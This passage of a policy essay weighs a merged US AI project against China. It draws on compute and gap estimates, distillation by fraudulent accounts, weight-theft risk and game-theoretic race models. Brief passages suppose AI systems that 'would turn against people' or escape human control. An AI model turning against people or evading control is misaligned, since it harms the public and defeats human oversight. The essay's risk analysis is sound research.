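If China is already racing, an American merger can't be blamed for starting the race. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has learned the real lessons of the bomb project, which were to invest in talent and fund research steadily. But a country could do both for decades without racing towards AGI, so this shows that China is serious about AI but not that it is racing.

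ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate on the question in early 2025 and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy. Much of the debate was about wording. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for the development of 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. A few months later, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task. But in February 2025, Gao Wen, the head of Peng Cheng Laboratory, who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the same newspaper that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Shortly before, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had promised that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

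More recent official statements are just as mixed. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). He named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. But top leaders have also said China should speed up AI development. Fear of American models could justify either tighter control at home or a faster programme.

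Company founders are more direct. Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek's destination is AGI, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls it the company's ultimate goal. Baidu's Robin Li, however, says today's best AI is far from AGI. These statements are good evidence of what the founders want, but they also have to impress investors and recruits, and they don't decide state policy.

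The Chinese government's spending looks less like a race than some of its language does. According to ChinaTalk, an earlier state "megaproject" for AI spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. A later ministry programme listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support over five years, or about $28 billion a year, for AI, robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aircraft.

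China is further behind in private investment. American companies raised $285.9 billion for AI in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese total, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Stanford cautions that the comparison misses much of China's state funding. Adding all of the Bank of China's $28 billion would bring China's total to about a seventh of the American figure, and other state funds would raise it further.

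It is unclear whether China lacks giant clusters because it doesn't want them or because it can't get the chips. ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small and underused sites. By late 2026 the chip shortage mattered more. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that American officials had tightened the rules on renting Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and that Zhipu had delayed its releases as a result. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

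China can't easily make up for this with its other strengths. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, explains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this doesn't help much without advanced chips and memory. Qian also doubts that Chinese researchers are returning home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers seem to have adapted to these limits by competing on other things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities.

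Some of the belief that China is racing to superintelligence comes from Americans who stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology leaders, investors and foundations appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-associated actors constructed almost all of this story. Rendall and colleagues add that the US and China have not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. People who stand to gain from a story can still be right, so the spending and chip figures are better evidence of whether China is racing than the story's origins.

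China could change course quickly if it wanted to, and it might gain more from a merger than the United States would because its researchers and chips are more scattered. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. In the AI 2027 forecast, consolidation gives China four to six times as much compute for AGI, a gain of 10 to 13 months by the pooling formula. But a merger might also end the competition that has let DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot each lead for a time.

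### Copying, and how far behind China is

Followers avoid much of the cost of research because the leader has already paid for the failures. They can read what the leader publishes and study any model whose weights it releases. Even a closed model shows them what is possible, so they can stop spending money on other approaches. This is called fast following, and it is easier than leading if the follower has enough chips to use what it learns.

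A follower can also train on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. It sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the leader's model displays its reasoning, the follower's model can learn that too. Sowetan quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute as saying that American laboratories use enormous amounts of compute to advance the frontier, while Chinese developers can learn from the resulting systems.

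American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of malicious and targeted distillation (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much it contributed.

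A merged project would have to choose between selling access to its models and keeping them secret. If it sold access, rivals could keep learning from the outputs, and within months of each release the project would lose much of the lead it had gained from pooling. Secrecy would end distillation, but also the revenue that helps to pay for chips. Companies can already make copying harder without a merger. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning, which is reportedly causing trouble for DeepSeek.

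The best Chinese models were probably six to nine months behind the best American ones in December 2026. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and expects the gap to have widened since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It suggests that chip controls and defences against distillation could together push the gap to nine months. That would be slightly longer than usual, since Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capability index from 2023 through 2025, with a range of 4 to 14.

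Other measures make the gap look much smaller. In September Mozilla put models with openly released weights, the best of which are mostly Chinese, three to six months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that such models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Stanford said the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was down to about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper.

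Most of this disagreement comes from comparing percentages with months. In December 2025, Epoch AI's index gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 144.6, which put DeepSeek 5% behind. But the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the same 7.4-point gap represented more than six months of progress. Adding 100 points to every score would cut the percentage gap to 3% without changing either model. On Artificial Analysis's index, Tom's Hardware found Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model at 47 in late November, a gap of 28%.

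How close China appears to be also depends on the date of the comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, shortly after its release, but had dropped to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better models. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match models like Claude Opus 4.8 at acting as an agent. A reader who judged only by these two models at release would have thought China had nearly caught up.

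Developers also choose benchmarks that suit them. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the gap between laboratories could be longer or shorter than the gap between their released models.

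### Stealing the weights

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the original at once, rather than the imperfect imitation that distillation produces some months later. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Over an office connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it out in just over two hours. A company that limited outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed would stretch the theft to three months and have a much better chance of noticing it.

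A rival that stole a model would still need chips to run it. If the American project had four times as much compute as its Chinese rival, it could run four times as many copies of the same model and would probably train the next one sooner. A single theft would therefore erase the lead only temporarily. But if the stolen model could do AI research, the rival could use it to build a successor, and if the rival kept its access, it could steal the next American model too.

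*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, each of which should probably stop attackers of a certain strength.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
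| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels help explain why a merger could make good security inadequate. An ordinary company might attract an SL4 operation, while a national project that Beijing considered a threat to its survival would attract an SL5 one. Stronger defences would therefore help only if they improved more than the attacks did.

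The insider cases that reached American courts in 2026 were about chips and software rather than stolen weights. In January a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. In May 2022 he had begun copying files about Google's AI supercomputers while getting involved with technology companies in China. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not discover the main theft until around the end of 2023.

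In February prosecutors charged three other engineers in California with taking processor secrets from Google and other companies. Some of the secrets allegedly ended up in Iran. Part of the alleged copying involved photographing computer screens, which network monitoring would not detect. These cases are a poor guide to how often theft succeeds, because undetected thefts don't reach court.

### One project to guard, or several

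A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money for each, and the government would probably give it the best protection it had. Forethought accepts this but expects Beijing to try harder to steal the model weights, and to start earlier, so attacks might begin before the new defences were ready. The paper suggests that a merger might protect the weights better against criminals and smaller states than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try.

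One unconvinced reader argued that several projects would be only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more projects meant more people who might talk or spy. Hadshar agreed that one project would probably be more secure than several, but thought the important question was whether several could be secure enough. She expected the government to be able to provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, to between two and five projects. Another reader doubted that the government would be both able and willing.

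If each of five companies has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 41%, which illustrates the critics' point about weak links. With three companies, it is 27%. A single project is safer than the five companies if its chance of theft is below 41%. But this calculation overstates the danger of having several companies, because stealing the fifth-best model would not give China the best one. It also assumes that the thefts are independent, whereas an attack that works against one company may well work against the others.

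Hadshar and a reader also disagreed about how many people would have access. The reader expected a merger to reduce weak points, since one project would need to check only one set of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. Hadshar replied that a project built to beat China would probably be larger than the companies it replaced. In her example, a project with 1,000 employees replaces three laboratories with 100 each. Whether a merger leaves more people to vet therefore depends on whether the government wants to secure existing research or greatly expand it.

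### What could remain of a ten-month gain

Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead and gains another ten by merging four equal laboratories. China responds by merging too. If its largest developer has 40% of the compute the state can pool, China gains about seven months by the same formula. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that China steals the weights, which would reduce the lead to zero. The 40% and 30% are guesses, and the example leaves out the time each side might lose in reorganising.

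| Months | Neither merges | Only the US merges | Both merge | Only China merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting lead | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| American pooling | 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Chinese pooling | 0 | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Lead without theft | 7 | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| Average lead with a 30% chance of theft | 4.9 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 0 |

If the American merger provokes the Chinese one, the ten-month gain shrinks to three months, and the risk of theft reduces it further to 2.1 months. If China was going to merge anyway, the American merger raises the average lead from zero to seven months. Evidence about China's intentions is therefore more useful here than a better estimate of American compute.

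The theft risk may not stay at 30% after a merger. If state protection cut it to 10%, the average lead with both countries merged would rise to nine months. If the risk rose to just over 50%, the United States would do no better than if neither country had merged. If China gained 10 to 13 months from pooling, as the AI 2027 figures imply, the American lead without theft would be only four to seven months, no better than before.

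Nobody knows how likely either merger is, but suppose there is a 20% chance that China merges if the United States doesn't and an 80% chance if it does. The American merger would then speed up China's progress by an average of 4.2 months, reducing the American gain from 10 months to 5.8 before accounting for any theft. A six-month delay in getting the American laboratories to work together would erase the remaining gain, unless China's merger also lost time.

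The averages also obscure the fact that theft would eliminate the whole lead. If each country merged its AI projects into one, the United States would have a 70% chance of being ten months ahead and a 30% chance of having no lead. If the theft took as long to discover as Ding's theft from Google, the US project's leaders could believe they were still ahead for the whole ten months.

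## How a race trades safety for speed

A ten-month lead makes a project safer only if its leaders spend some of those months on precautions. The number of months they can spare depends on how far behind the rival is and how much losing matters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this choice, which researchers still use to think about AI races.

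### The Armstrong model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which measures how quickly it could finish if it took no precautions. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so adding safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

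A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). When μ is large, talent and resources usually decide the race. When μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so recklessness decides the race and no team takes any precautions.

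Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. The teams are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing only its own choice. Teams in a real race might reach this equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for teams that know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's.

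Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, s. Suppose one team lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But in a race between n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state of ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

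A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends only on enmity and its lead over the second-place team.

The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when μ is 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
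|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and it rises with enmity between teams. Five teams are more dangerous than two throughout the table, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than recklessness. In one such case, where the relative importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

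A national project would probably be more secretive than the companies it replaced, so each country would know less about the other's progress. In the table, moving from public to private knowledge with two teams raises the risk from 42% to 56% when e is 0.5, but lowers it from 42% to 33% when e is 1 and μ is 2. Secrecy helps mainly when the rivals are very hostile and talent and resources matter a lot. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

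### How much safety a lead can buy

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. If the follower accepts second place, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. To win instead, the follower has to lower its own safety to just under s − D, and its payoff is then almost exactly s − D. It will stay behind as long as

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

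The leader wants as much safety as it can get, because s is also its own chance of success. It therefore chooses s = min(1, D/e), a result Armstrong and colleagues give for public knowledge. The follower never overtakes the leader, but the leader can't choose a higher s because the follower could then overtake it.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can set safety as high as 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If it tried 0.6, the follower could win by setting its own safety just below 0.4. The follower's expected payoff would then be just below 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it lost. The table shows how this case changes after a merger on the leader's side.

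| Situation | Lead D | Enmity e | Safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any merger | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Pooling doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The merger also doubles enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The rival then closes half the gap | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

If a merger widens the lead and changes nothing else, the risk falls by two-thirds. But if it also alarms the rival, that whole reduction can disappear, and once the rival catches up a little, the risk is higher than before the merger. As long as the leader has to give up some safety to stay ahead, a merger reduces the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity.

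Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, which measures how much a team minds losing, but the limit on the leader's safety in this calculation depends on the follower's e. While the United States is ahead, that limit depends on how much China minds losing. If a merger of American projects made China more afraid of losing, it would therefore make the American project less safe, even if the United States were no more hostile than before.

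Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, so applying this to the leads in the previous section requires an assumption. Suppose they would slow a project by 24 months, so that a lead of that length corresponds to D = 1. With enmity (e) at 0.5, the seven-month American lead leaves a 42% risk of disaster. If each country merges its projects and the lead grows to ten months, the risk drops to 17%. If the mergers also raise enmity to 1, the risk rises to 58%. The mergers reduce the risk only if enmity stays below about 0.71.

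These percentages are illustrative. The model assumes that every precaution slows a project by the same amount, while real precautions range from quick tests to stopping development for a year. It also treats the race as a single event with one winner, whereas a real project would have to choose between safety and speed again with each new AI system.

A low s in the model corresponds to several losses in practice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Racing also wastes much of the safety research. A test for dangerous abilities is useful only if somebody can stop the project when the model fails it, and a project in a tight race may be unable to stop. Some of the necessary work, such as passing laws or making an agreement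 with China, isn't technical, and faster AI development does little to speed it up.

Supporters of racing reply that slowing down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and may eventually use them as assistants. This is partly right, since results from weak models may not apply to strong ones. But it is mainly a reason to build a more capable model and then spend longer studying it, which a close competitor makes difficult.

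### Does a bigger lead reduce racing?

In the Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar argue that the bigger the American lead, the less reason the United States has to race. Speeding up now could therefore reduce racing overall, by giving the project time to slow down later. They add in a footnote that the claim is more likely to hold if the winner takes everything, if the competitors are fully rational and if they judge the lead correctly. The Armstrong model assumes all three conditions, and it supports the claim as long as e stays the same.

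Davidson and Hadshar suspect that irrationality and misjudgement only add noise, without pushing systematically towards more racing or less. One reason to doubt this is that the Manhattan Project raced against a German crash programme that didn't exist. A government that would rather overestimate its rival than underestimate it will tend to think its lead is shorter than it is, and race harder than it needs to.

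If a country overestimates its lead, the mistake can make the race safer. Suppose each country has merged its AI projects into one, the United States believes it is ten months ahead, and China has secretly stolen the weights and drawn level. With e at 0.5 and full precautions still adding two years, the Americans go on working at a safety level of 0.83. China can win by being only slightly less careful, so the risk of disaster stays at about 17%. If the Americans discover the theft, both sides know that the lead is zero, and in the model neither takes any precautions. Real countries would surely react less drastically, but they would still cut precautions.

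The winner-takes-all condition causes a different problem, because the size of the prize may depend on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that slightly better AI may not be enough to dominate a rival, and that a country might need, say, a system at capability level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. If so, a country that loses narrowly loses little and its enmity should be moderate, while a country that expects to lose by a wide margin could end up under the winner's control. Pooling would then increase both D and e, which is why the risk in the example above returned to 60%.

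*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, changes the result more fundamentally. It models states that can either deploy a risky technology early or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A longer lead is then safer, as in the Armstrong model. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, the laggard will cut corners and gamble on winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

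In the Armstrong model with public knowledge, by contrast, the follower never gambles, because the leader always lowers its own safety just enough to deter it. Under the Stafford model, the most dangerous rival is a bitter one that could still win, but only by being reckless. An American merger might reduce the danger if it put China far out of reach, but could increase the danger if it left China a few months behind and badly frightened. The previous section's estimates of the lead after a merger ranged from four to 17 months, and nobody knows where in that range a rival would start or stop gambling.

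Stafford and his co-authors also found that making a technology safer may tempt states to use its most dangerous versions, which they had been avoiding, and that this cancels some or all of the benefit. For example, a project that discovered a better way to control its models might train more powerful ones sooner.

A large lead could also rule out a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines pacts in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

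### Racing between companies at home

A merger would at least seem to end the race between American companies. Applying the condition from the two-team case to each follower separately gives an estimate of how much difference this would make. Suppose the leading American company is 0.05 ahead of its closest domestic competitor, which minds losing only a little (e = 0.2), and 0.2 ahead of China, which has an e of 0.5. The domestic competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.25, and China limits it to 0.4. The lower limit applies, so the risk of disaster without a merger is 75%.

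A merger removes the domestic limit, and the risk falls to 60% even if pooling adds nothing to the lead over China. The Chinese limit keeps the risk from falling further. If the domestic competitor's e had been only 0.1, its limit would have been 0.5, and ending the domestic race would have made no difference. If the merger raised China's e from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk would return to 75%.

Armstrong and colleagues saw merging as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. They also mentioned joint projects as a way for rival nations to reduce enmity. A national project reduces the number of teams but not the enmity between nations, because it combines companies that mostly don't regard each other's success as a disaster and leaves out the rival nation that might.

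Rivalry between teams might survive inside the project, but a director could order them to stop, which no company can do to its competitors.

Competition can also improve safety. Davidson and Hadshar note that companies have reasons to look for flaws in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A sceptical reader of their paper replied that he had seen no such race to the top in the previous year. Companies published little safety research that competitors could use directly in their products, and some had no serious safety policy. The White House Accord came later, but it followed a series of accidents, so it is weak evidence of whether customers reward safety.

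The same reader thought having more projects was dangerous even without a race. He compared each project to a draw from an urn that contains some AI systems that would turn against people. One bad draw could cause a catastrophe, so he wanted few draws and a careful inspection of each. Davidson answered that one good project might save the rest, by finding a way to make AI reliably safe or by producing convincing evidence that the usual methods fail.

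Suppose each project has a 40% chance of solving the safety problem. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one solves it is 92%, but the chance that all five do is only 1%. With a single project, both chances are 40%. Davidson guesses that having at least one success matters more than having every project succeed for today's systems and those of the next few years, and that this could reverse once AI is powerful enough to design weapons that could destroy civilisation. If he is right, merging early would lose useful experiments while failures are still survivable.

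Regulation could remove the domestic race without a merger. In the example with China, a law requiring every American company to keep its safety at 0.4 or higher would produce the same 60% risk as merging them. Companies could no longer gain on each other by going lower, and each would keep its own researchers and ideas. Neither the law nor a merged project could usefully raise safety much above 0.4, because China would then gain by overtaking.

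Enforcement matters more for a law than for a merger, since a company that cheats can win. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) illustrates this by having language models play a simplified AI race, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round. Safe work moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe work by 1.5. Each company earns 1 for the round if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe. When they differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe play always earns more in the round, but it later brings a growing risk of losing everything.

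*To regulate or not* (2019) adds a chance that a company is caught doing unsafe work, in which case nobody uses its products and it earns nothing that round. With the payoffs above, if that chance is higher than about 58%, safe development earns more whatever the other company does. A large prize for finishing first would raise that threshold. Inspectors would need to catch most unsafe work, but not all of it.

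An easier approach is to make losing less bad for companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the Armstrong model to companies that each promise in advance to share any enormous profits. A company that expects a share of the winner's profits has a lower e. In the example, halving the domestic competitor's e from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise its limit to 0.5, so the domestic race would no longer matter, even without a merger or an inspector.

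All of this assumes that safety rules slow developers down, which Abiri (2025) disputes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that trading regulation for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules do slow development and the extra speed makes the country more secure, and he rejects all three. Part of his case against lasting leads is that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, but a small percentage gap can still mean a lead of several months. His more interesting claim is that clear rules can help companies, though much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, so it may not carry over to AI.

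If he is even partly right, shortening the time that safety precautions take could help more than a merger. If full precautions took one year instead of two, a seven-month lead would give a D of 0.58 instead of 0.29. With e at 0.5, the leader could then choose total safety without a merger.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The Armstrong model assumes that both sides are already racing. But each government must first decide whether to race, which depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. Many supporters of a national project see this decision as something like a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs here come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of this view, and only the order of the numbers matters.

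| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

The United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each gets a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back is worthless without enforcement, because each side would break it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

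*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Each side now wants to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable once they occur. The two governments no longer want to cheat each other, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

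Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of those who support racing, who hold that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this and care most about their own survival. But if the advantage is decisive, a rival has strong reasons to attack before another state gains it. AI could give one country such an advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up, and people are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that fast. A few officials who controlled such a system could also dominate their own country, not just others. Because the winner of the race would still have to get past all these dangers, they give winning alone a value of 2 and mutual restraint a value of 10.

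How much trust this requires depends on the payoffs. With those in the table, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that China will too. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that threshold would be 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect, but this follows only if the gap between winning alone and mutual restraint is as large as they think.

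In one of the paper's own examples, holding back requires much more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which it considers equally bad. A state that cares only about survival would go ahead unless it were more than 90% sure that China would not build one. The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy at home, and including them would lower that threshold. Still, it shows that a government with moderate fears about losing control could accept most of the paper's reasoning and race anyway.

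A leader who values winning alone more than mutual restraint will race even when he fully trusts the other side. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security more than dominance, but a president might prefer a world under American leadership to a balance with China, or believe that his own engineers would keep control of the AI. He might also gain personally from the concentration of power that makes the outcome worse for his citizens.

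There is evidence that some influential people think this way and that they can change their minds. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. But Amodei runs a company rather than a country, and Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, still talks mainly about the risk of not being first.

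### What has to be true for racing to make sense

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing. Two resemble premises of the case for centralising: that whoever controls AGI while competitors lack it has a decisive strategic advantage, and that somebody else is already racing or is likely to start. The other two are that developers can soon build AGI, or something similarly powerful, and that a country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets the advantage.

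The case for trading safety for speed assumes that a rival is also racing and that finishing first would bring a decisive advantage. The first assumption looks weaker, given the evidence from China. A decisive advantage may also require a long lead as well as an early finish. If either assumption is false, the country would be accepting a higher risk of disaster for an advantage that doesn't exist or that nobody else was trying to gain.

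Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept all four for part of their argument, and then change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma step by step until it becomes a trust dilemma. They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing raises several separate risks of catastrophe. They cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage may be unattainable. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and perhaps of deterrence.

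The paper's conclusion depends mostly on the last change to the payoffs. After the first two changes, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, so a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival is racing. The paper's claim that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point is true only of strict dominance, and a cautious government would still race. The conclusion therefore requires cooperation to be worth clearly more than winning, and the paper leaves open how likely the two governments are to achieve cooperation.

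The level of danger can turn one kind of game into the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the same payoffs per round as the companies' game above and adds a prize of 100 for finishing first. Over a whole race, two safe companies expect 59 each, while two unsafe ones expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If only one company is unsafe, it expects 121.6, multiplied by the same chance, and the safe one expects 5.4.

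| Chance that always being unsafe ends in disaster | What the companies face |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both do better if both are unsafe |
| 13% to 51% | Prisoner's dilemma: both would prefer mutual safety, but each gains by being unsafe |
| 52% to 92% | Trust dilemma: mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both stable |
| Above 92% | Each prefers to be safe whatever the other does |

Two governments that disagreed only about how dangerous AI is could therefore think they were playing different games. One that put the risk at 20% would see a prisoner's dilemma, and one that put it at 60% would see a trust dilemma. The exact boundaries between the two dilemmas depend on the size of the prize, and in this game the disaster hits only the reckless company. The experiment's main finding was that players who fell behind became more reckless, which fits the worry about frustrated laggards.

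*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gets a similar result for two companies that can change their speed at any time. When the danger is moderate, racing and holding back can both be stable. Faster progress in safety research, greater danger and more patience all make holding back more likely. But when the danger rises in proportion to how far AI has outrun safety research, racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI can, so the companies still need to trust each other.

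It is harder to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on this case, because they think no rival is certain to race and that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to do so. In all the payoff tables above, the country should race too, but that depends on treating domination by the rival as the worst possible outcome, or nearly so. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A leader who agreed with Compton, and who thought a second racer would make extinction much more likely, would hold back even if the rival were certain to race.

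## Whether a single project invites sabotage or war

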